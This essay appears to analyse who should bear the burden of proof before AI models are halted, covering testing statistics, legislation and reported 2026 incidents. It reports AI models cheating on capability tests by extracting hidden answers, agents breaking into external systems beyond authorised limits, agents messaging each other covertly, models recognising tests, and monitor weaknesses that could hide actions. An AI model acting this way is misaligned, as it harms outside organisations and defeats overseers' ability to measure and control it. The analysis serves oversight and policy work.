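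A halt may also carry risks, even when the model is dangerous. Users might switch to less careful rivals, or researchers might lose a tool they need for defence. If those risks add a cost of *R* to every halt, the break-even becomes (*F* + *R*) / (*F* + *M*). In the version with the $20 trillion outbreak, an *R* of $4 billion raises it from 5% to about 24%, so the models should stay in use. If *R* is as large as *M*, halting is never worthwhile. Much of the disagreement about pausing AI is about the size of *R*, which a biology trial cannot measure.

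### Righetti's case for harder tests

The burden of proof would matter much less if a test gave a clear answer. Righetti (2024) argued in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that the tests of the time could not give one, because a sceptic could explain away every pass. If a model can work out why an experiment failed, the sceptic can say that a beginner would not know what to ask it. If the model helps beginners with exercises in a real laboratory, the sceptic can still object that making a weapon is harder.

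Companies were responding by making each new test slightly harder. Righetti feared that models would soon match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a pause. Part of this soon happened. By early 2025, according to his later post for METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities, and people still disagreed about whether such models were dangerous.

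Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that almost anyone would accept. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, three months and the promise of a large reward, and would have to buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves. If that test proved impractical or unethical, experts and officials should still agree in advance on some test realistic enough to justify costly action. They would also have to agree on what success rate would be alarming enough, and he was unsure whether it should be 5% or 50%.

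Righetti assumes that whoever wants a halt must justify it. He cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a respectable reason for a prove-danger rule, but it can also support a prove-safety rule. The belief that a model is safe may be just as controversial, and the people exposed to an outbreak could reasonably reject it.

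The 2025 trial came closer to his proposal than any earlier public study. It was easier in some ways, because participants received a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate tasks rather than a whole project, yet hardly anyone finished. When almost everyone fails a hard test, with or without AI, the result reveals little about the AI. Hard tests suit a prove-danger rule, since passing one is good evidence of danger. A prove-safety rule is better served by easy tests, because a model that fails one without deliberately underperforming is probably safe. A regulator that moved the burden of proof but kept the old tests could get the wrong kind of evidence.

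Parry and colleagues asked 65 forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk again once the trial's results were known. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The shift is modest, but it shows that a trial can be useful to someone weighing probabilities even when it satisfies neither burden of proof.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to experts matters more than its help to beginners and would come first. If so, even a perfect trial of beginners could clear a dangerous model. Righetti accepts that his trial covered only one kind of threat, and expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. He also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do for people who have had longer to learn to use them. For example, 40% of the participants with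 AI never showed it a picture of their work.

Trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and by the time the results appeared, Anthropic had reached Claude Opus 4.6. Righetti suggests running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests on each model in between, provided developers can still change their safeguards after release. He thinks the $1.9 million cost is less of an obstacle than finding people able to run such a trial. He also wants companies to have their safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

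Another possibility is to respond in stages. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, proposes warning levels below the main limit, based on how far a model removes the obstacles that stop people. The small but consistent lead at 21 of 22 steps might have reached such a level and triggered extra safeguards. The decision on whether to halt the models could then have waited for better evidence.

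### When the scoring decides the result

Even an agreed test needs a rule for scoring it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which would take a person a day.

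The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, and scoring the model this way gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

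A rule might require a halt for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. If graders mark cheating as failure, the whole interval lies below the limit, so the developer could meet a prove-safety rule. If they exclude those attempts, the interval runs from far below the limit to far above it, and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If they count cheating as success, the estimate is more than five times the limit. Whoever writes the marking guide could therefore determine the outcome, even after drafters have spent months negotiating the burden of proof.

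METR's usual method is sensible for measuring how much useful work a model can do. It is less suitable for judging danger, because a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test has shown a different, worrying ability. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores OpenAI had shared, and from the general trend in AI, that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

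On one set of questions about unusual biological knowledge, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 if its best answer out of 30 attempts counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. This is a fair assumption about a beginner, but an expert might recognise a good answer.

Testers sometimes have good reasons to change the marking. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the participants had finished, because the supplies they had handed out made the original mark unrealistic. They did this before they knew which results came from people with AI, so they could not have chosen a mark to favour either group. A treaty could require testers to make any such change before they know which group each result came from.

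### Why rare failures resist testing

The biology trial at least produced a few successes to count, but someone testing for loss of control may have to show that an event almost never happens. Barten suggested limiting the risk that people lose control of a general AI system to 0.002% a year, a figure borrowed from nuclear safety.

Suppose testers run several systems for a year and none escapes. If each system's true yearly risk of escape is *p*, the chance of no escapes in *n* system-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is below *p*, the testers need that chance to be no more than 5%. For small risks, this requires about *n* = 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of 0.002%, or 0.00002, the testers need about 150,000 system-years without an escape. A single escape would raise the requirement to about 237,000.

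A company could reach the first total by running 150,000 copies of its model for a year, or 1.8 million copies for a month. But the formula assumes the trials are independent, and copies of a model share flaws. If an unusual instruction would make one copy try to escape, it would probably do the same to all of them. If the testers never give that instruction, every copy passes. A month-long run would also miss any failure that takes longer to develop.

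The formula also assumes that the trials represent real use. Users will make requests that the testers never thought of, and connect the model to tools that did not exist during testing. Each significant update produces a somewhat different system, so the old results are weaker evidence about it. Testers also have to keep the model contained in case it tries to escape, so they cannot reproduce the freedom it would have after release. And models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

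A developer would therefore have to rely on a safety case that combines tests with other arguments, though *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that safety cases often depend on test results too.

Evaluators who have to prove danger need much less data if the model escapes during the test. A model exactly at the limit would have only about a 2% chance of escaping even once in 1,000 system-years, so a single escape in a test of that size would be strong evidence that the model is over the limit. But a model with 100 times the permitted risk would still have about an 82% chance of getting through 100 system-years without an escape, and a prove-danger rule would then leave it in use.

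## The agent incidents of 2026 and how quickly halts followed

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached external computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work that year, and the dates give a rough measure of how quickly a halt follows signs of danger. These halts did not test a treaty, because they were voluntary and each company judged its own evidence, chose what to stop and decided when to start again.

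### When the companies found out and when they told others

| Incident | Date of the event | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | From 19 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | 10 September, to the Australian government | Unknown |
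| OpenAI's agents exceed their instructions on US government websites | Summer | Unknown | 25 September | 25 September, on one account |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Unknown | 30 July | Start unknown, announced 31 August |
| Google's test | May | Unknown | Confirmed in September | Unknown |
| An OpenAI research model gains internet access | 20 September | Unknown, probably the same day | By 25 September | About 20 September, on OpenAI's count |

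Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had discovered its own part in it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that they had already been cancelled, and realised that its own agents had carried out the attack.

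Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But it could not stop the models behind the attack because it did not know whose they were. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time but did not know about the intrusion. Evaluators under a treaty could lack the same information unless victims and developers both had to report to them.

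The delay was much longer in the Medicare case. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days later, and said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The company may have known for most of that time, or it may have discovered the incident only in September while reviewing its agents' past activity. A duty to report would fix late disclosure, but late discovery calls for better monitoring.

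The same uncertainty affects the cases at Anthropic and Google. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Google also confirmed its May case at least three months after it happened.

The table is also far from complete. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

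Most of the dates come from the companies. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evidence for what OpenAI knew before the attack and how it responded afterwards therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

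### Early signs before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an account that is fairly damaging to the company. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI's security team opened an investigation the next day, repaired the faults it knew about and had rebuilt the service by 8 July. Cybersecurity tests then resumed, and the agents got back onto the internet that same day.

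How slow the halt was depends on which of these events counts as the first evidence of danger.

| Possible first evidence | Date | Days until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves a message for others | 12 May | 68 |
| An agent reaches the internet | 26 May | 54 |
| OpenAI opens a security investigation | 5 July | 14 |
| The attack on Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 8 |
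| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 3 |
| OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert | 19 July | 0 |

A lower standard of proof would have led to an earlier halt, though not always a sensible one. The first message was an agent asking others for a missing file, and a company that stopped work over every message like that would get little done. OpenAI's decision to resume tests in July is harder to defend, because it had repaired the known faults but apparently had not established that the agents could no longer get out. A rule requiring proof of safety before a restart would have required that evidence, although testers might still have missed the route that the agents soon found.

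The people who handled the July investigation also did not know how much the agents had communicated. The relevant observations were more than a month old, but the leaders responsible for the response had not learned why they mattered. A strict burden of proof would not have helped much, because decision-makers can weigh only the evidence they receive. OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules about when staff must pass on a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

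OpenAI has also tried to make the first stop almost automatic. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it aims to raise the alarm within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the behaviour. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Unless they do, a halt should follow about an hour after detection. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

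OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitors were not running on the tests in question. The estimate may also be too optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the attack to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. Future agents may misbehave in ways the monitors have not been adjusted to catch.

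### OpenAI's summer halt

OpenAI began halting the cybersecurity tests on 19 July. The next day, it shut down the service that ran isolated computing environments for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it quarantined the weights of the internal model that had led the attack.

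On 18 August, OpenAI announced a further halt, which covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and lasted two weeks. OpenAI cited both the attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so the attack alone might not have caused a pause of that length.

OpenAI continued much of its work, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company later wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, which was 39 days after it had traced the attack.

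OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running that model had copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face and posted it publicly. The company argued that customers used its models with safeguards the tests had lacked. In a later experiment, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That is a reasonable argument for treating the product differently from the test version. But a treaty that halts "a model" would have to specify whether the halt covers the weights, and so every product built on them, or only the unsafe way of running them.

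Before resuming a piece of work, OpenAI checked whether it could do so safely under the new security requirements. Some work stayed paused until engineers had moved it to safer systems, and safety and alignment research had priority. This was close to a prove-safety rule, under which whoever wants to end a halt must show that restarting is safe. OpenAI still made that judgment itself, although its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the incident, as OpenAI (2026) had announced in July.

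### The September pause and its end

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models at most five days later, though accounts differ on the date. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), dates the decision to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's later statement that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which implies that it started around 20 September. Both dates could be right if OpenAI stopped the affected run first and widened the halt later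 that week.

OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test its defences, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and restarted training. The public learned of this on 23 October, 22 days after the restart, so nobody outside the company could have objected to the evidence before OpenAI acted on it.

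The published evidence is also open to objection. OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. This may be an acceptable standard if the monitors work and staff respond quickly. But on 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems in a separate review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

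A treaty could require public notice before a halt ends. The developer would submit its evidence, and outside evaluators would have a fixed period to examine it. In September this would probably have made the pause longer, since 11 days is not much time to repeat another team's security tests.

### Other work that the companies held back

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned public release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. It is not known when the tests first showed the problem, so the lag between finding it and shelving the model cannot be calculated. Shelving a release does not stop internal training or testing, where several of the year's incidents began.

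On 31 August, Anthropic announced two halts, both its own decision. It had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations, the type of work in which its models had breached the three organisations. It had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

These narrow halts disrupt less work than stopping a whole laboratory, and they may be enough if the company has correctly identified the cause. If it has not, the problem can continue in work that nobody stopped. OpenAI's July repairs failed similarly, because the team fixed the faults it knew about and the agents found others.

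### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In November, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from that month to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said the decision was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

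Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while it ran more tests, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

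In form, this is a small prove-safety rule. Training waits until Anthropic has shown, to itself, that its safeguards are good enough, and if the evidence is still inconclusive in January, the delay should continue. But the company has not said publicly what would satisfy it. An indefinite extension also seems unlikely, because Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

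Anthropic delayed the run before anything went wrong, so there is no lag to measure. Delaying a run is also probably cheaper than interrupting one, since the developer doesn't leave a half-trained model or a reserved cluster idle. But nobody can tell afterwards whether the delay prevented anything.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help develop the next one, so that researchers can examine it. For legislation, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. By comparison, 69 days passed between the first message that OpenAI's agents left for each other and the day OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face. This suggests that a short wait helps only if someone is already checking the right records. The comparison isn't close, though, because OpenAI was not systematically looking for such behaviour, and people who were looking might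 have found it within two weeks.

### How much AI could change during a review

A review also has to keep up with AI progress. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, was doubling every 4.2 months, and in June Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four. At a doubling time of four months, the time horizon of the best models grows over *t* months by a factor of

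2^(*t*/4)

The table compares this with two other METR estimates of the doubling time: 89 days since 2024, and about seven months in the older trend from 2019 to 2025.

| Length of review | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 6.7 times | 2.2 times |

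If the best model at the start of a review could do tasks that take a person ten hours, and that length doubled every four months, the best model would manage 14-hour tasks after two months, 20-hour tasks after four and 40-hour tasks after eight. It would not necessarily be four times as dangerous by then. The estimates come largely from software tasks, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Danger may also jump when a model becomes able to complete the last step of an attack, or barely rise if the extra ability is harmless.

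The trend describes successive models, and a finished model changes little while evaluators study it, so under a prove-danger rule evaluators can fall a model behind. If they take four months to show that a model is dangerous, the developer can keep using it throughout, and may by then have a successor that handles tasks twice as long. Unless the finding also covers the successor, the evaluators must start again. A study as long as the biology trial, which took a team more than a year, would leave them further behind, because at the same rate the time horizon would grow eightfold in a year.

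The lags after the most visible incidents were far shorter. OpenAI's first stop came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and expected growth in that time was only about 5%. The delay still mattered because the attack had ended six days before the halt began. A model can do serious harm in much less time than a review takes, so a prove-danger rule needs some power to stop the model temporarily while evaluators assemble their case.

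OpenAI's halts also probably came faster than they would under a treaty that requires evaluators to make the case for stopping. The company held the records and could stop the work without persuading anyone else. An outside institute would have to obtain the records, reach a finding and get a government to enforce it. The institute might start sooner, since it would have less reason to overlook a problem, but these incidents don't show whether it would.

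Under a prove-safety rule, the model is already stopped, so a slow review does not leave a dangerous system running. The delay instead hurts the developer and anyone who would have benefited from a safe model. Amodei considers even a six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by about 27% in six weeks. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so an eight-month review that applied only in the United States could use up most or all of the American lead.

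If the rule covered every leading developer, a review would put each of them at much less of a disadvantage relative to the others. Progress would also slow, because the trend depends on companies continuing to train and release better models, so the growth shown in the table would be an overestimate. Patients, businesses and researchers would still wait longer for useful systems. Governments would be tempted to limit that wait with a deadline like the one in the 1938 drug law, and an evaluator that missed it would have to prove danger after all.

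## Who must convince whom in recent AI bills

When OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in 2026, each company judged its own evidence. A law would normally have a court or regulator judge it, and a few words in the law can decide who has to persuade them. Those words changed a good deal while California legislators worked on SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

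### How SB 1047 lost its proof of safety

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. One hazardous capability was making it much easier to create a biological weapon that kills many people. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and consider how others might modify the model after training.

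A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that couldn't make it could still train the model, but had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and follow a written safety protocol. Doubt therefore counted against the developer, as it does under a prove-safety rule, but it usually led to extra duties instead of a halt. The developer also judged the evidence itself, although it had to certify its conclusion to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

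By May the determination had become a "limited duty exemption", which required "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability. Legislators later removed the exemption. In August they also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in the developer's remaining duty to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties. The bill Newsom vetoed still banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

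A standard of assurance concerns the model, whereas a standard of care concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose a company runs every test a careful company would run, but the results do not settle whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The company could not have made a positive safety determination. Under the final wording, it would probably have met the standard of reasonable care and could have released the model unless the remaining risk was unreasonable. California's attorney general would have had to sue to stop the release, and in an ordinary civil case the side that sues must prove its claim by a preponderance of the evidence. Most of the burden therefore moved from the developer to the state over six months.

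Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, which had little to do with the burden of proof. The law that California passed the following year requires less. According to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, it has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois will add yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. In the terms of *Schaffer v. Weast*, developers bear a burden of production under these laws, but they do not have to persuade anyone that a model is safe before releasing it.

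### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In autumn 2026, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October. A week later, Anthropic had still not published the full text, and Neely (2026) predicted in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" would matter more than the headline clause.

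The best short account of Anthropic's proposed bill is the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk that it would do over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only Commerce could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order it.

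This is a fairly demanding prove-danger rule. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that Commerce alone could not stop a model, even after deciding that the risk was imminent. The list of causes is also short and leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's own ASL-3 safeguards cover.

The bill's scope is in dispute. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a critic who claims that the draft defines frontier models as those trained with 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. But Anthropic based the draft on a policy framework it had published in June, which covers only developers whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. If the draft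 keeps that restriction, the lower compute threshold would add few companies and would mainly bring in older or smaller models from companies the bill already covers.

### A hypothetical model under the draft

Suppose a large developer has a new model that is good at hacking. With its safeguards off, it breaks into a simulated electricity network in three of 20 attempts. The safeguards make it refuse, but testers have found a prompt that sometimes gets around them.

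The developer tests the model, publishes its report and releases the model. It does not need anyone's approval to do this.

Some time later, an outside evaluator registered with Commerce reviews the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes these reviews as periodic, so the model could be in use for months before one takes place. If the evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. That deadline does not limit how long the assessment takes. An evaluator that could not rule out a disaster but found no imminent risk would probably not have to report anything under this provision, although that kind of doubt led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

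Suppose the evaluator does report the model, and estimates a 10% chance that someone will use it to cause more than $1 billion in damage in the next few months. The developer's experts estimate 1%. Commerce must then decide whether to go to court. If it does, the judge faces two questions that are easy to confuse: how likely the harm must be to count as a risk, and how sure the judge must be that the harm is that likely.

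If a 10% chance is enough and the civil standard applies, Commerce has to show that its evaluator's estimate is more likely right than the developer's. If the judge finds the two sets of experts equally convincing, Commerce loses because it is the side asking for the order. But the judge might read "imminent risk" to mean that the harm itself must be likely, and then Commerce loses even if everyone accepts the 10% estimate. General American law leans toward this stricter reading. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that whoever seeks a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Unless the bill set a different test, the developer's lawyers would surely cite that case.

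The $1 billion figure does not help here, because it measures how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. A model almost certain to cause $900 million in damage would fall below the limit. A model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage would have a much larger expected damage, but a judge might not consider a 1% chance a foreseeable, near-term risk.

The model stays in use until the judge rules. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours in urgent cases. Finding the problem and assembling the evidence are likely to take longer. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, so it could have ended before an evaluator's 72-hour limit ran out.

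The word "imminent" suits hacking better than biological weapons, which an attacker might need months to make. Karnofsky gives the example of someone with six months to spend. In the first month, the model is already giving dangerous advice, but the attack is not imminent. By the time it is, the attacker may no longer need the model, and halting the model would achieve little. A drafter could fix this by applying "imminent" to the model's dangerous help instead of to the attack.

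### The reasons for requiring a judge

A judge protects developers from a government that wants to halt a model for some other reason. Anthropic has cause to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June, CNA reports, the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The government used export controls, which do not require a judge's approval in advance.

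The draft would bar every department other than Commerce from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. That might not have prevented the June suspension, because Commerce administers most export controls. The requirement to go to court first might have prevented it if the bill applied that requirement to Commerce's existing powers as well as the new one. A halt that the government can impose for any reason is not conditional in any useful sense, so some outside check seems reasonable. But a judge could also provide that check soon after a halt begins, while the model is off the market.

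The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In September, Semafor reported that a third proposal, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text was not yet public, but Cruz said it concerned catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. According to Tam, Congress had not passed any of the federal proposals by late November.

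### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that would give the government much more power than his company's draft. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, not only before release. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the models. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

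The essay proposes two grounds for blocking a model, unacceptable risk and capability. Hot Air summarises the power to block for unacceptable risk as covering release, training and internal use, "subject to a defined administrative process". For capability, an agency would set thresholds. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying the government would block models that reach them "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The risk would not have to be imminent. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, names the US government's AI testing body, CAISSI, as a suitable agency and proposes no figures for the thresholds.

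These two grounds would probably put the burden on different parties. An agency that wanted to block a model for unacceptable risk would be asking for a change, so it would have to make the case unless the law provided otherwise. The Supreme Court took that view of federal administrative hearings in *Greenwich Collieries*. But the agency would be making the case to itself or to its own hearing officers. A developer that disagreed would have to sue, and American courts usually accept an agency's findings of fact if there is reasonable evidence for them. The developer would therefore more likely have to win in court to end a halt under the essay, whereas Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to win in court before a halt begins.

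The capability thresholds work more like Barten's treaty, in which the burden moves to developers partway through. The agency would first establish that a model had crossed a threshold, but the word "without" leaves unclear who must then show whether its safety had kept up. In an unclear case, the developer would win if the agency had to prove that the improvements were missing, but the model would stay blocked if the developer had to prove that it had made them. A checkpoint system that Amodei has also suggested points to the stricter reading, which puts the burden on the developer. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says that a model that reached a threshold under this system would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance.

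"Corresponding" is also hard to apply. If a model is twice as good at finding software flaws, it is not obvious what would count as a matching gain in safety. The agency could avoid the comparison by attaching a fixed list of safeguards to each threshold, much as Anthropic's early policy did. That would be easier to enforce, but someone would have to choose the safeguards before knowing what the model could do.

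The blog thezvi supports requiring risk assessments but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. It points out that Anthropic has one safety framework for California's law but works from another, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can satisfy a duty to file an assessment with a document that persuades nobody, so the duty constrains the company only if an inadequate assessment blocks the model.

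### The waiting period

Amodei's proposal on AI that improves AI would restrict companies without requiring a finding of danger. A company that has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

This is a halt by default, limited to one use of the model. The company could still sell the model and use older ones to develop its successor. Hot Air expects narrow exceptions for work on safety and security, which would matter a good deal because much of the work is hard to classify. For example, a model that finds mistakes in a company's training code may make the next model both safer and more capable. Courts usually ask whoever relies on an exception to show that it applies, and a bill could state this rule expressly.

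Nobody has to prove anything about the model's safety during the first 60 to 90 days. The wait applies only if someone decides that the model's capabilities are "significantly greater", so a developer could avoid it by advancing in small steps. Three successive models that each improve by 15% on some measure produce a total gain of 52%, though none may look significantly better than the one before. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that went through a waiting period.

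When the period ends, the company may use the model as it likes, so it matters a great deal who has to justify more time. Similarly, the 1938 drug law let a firm sell its drug if the regulator had not refused within 60 days.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the relevant sentence, under which the wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and a qualified agency could choose to lengthen it. The word "initially" suggests that the agency would lengthen the period for all models as AI advances, rather than extend it for one model that worries it. In that case, the agency would need general evidence that 90 days had become too short, and the developer of a particular model could do little to affect the result. American agencies also normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, which often takes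 a year or more, so the agency could not use this power to delay a model whose waiting period is about to end.

A power to extend the wait for a single model would be more useful, but the law would need a standard for when to use it. Suppose that on day 80 of a 90-day wait, evaluators have found that the model often recognises when they are testing it, but they do not know whether it behaves differently in real use.

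| What the law requires for an extension | Result on day 90 |
|---|---|
| The agency must show that the model is dangerous | The wait ends |
| The agency must show that an important question is still open and that it can probably answer it in the extra time | The wait continues for a fixed period |
| The agency may extend unless the developer shows that the model is safe | The wait continues, perhaps indefinitely |

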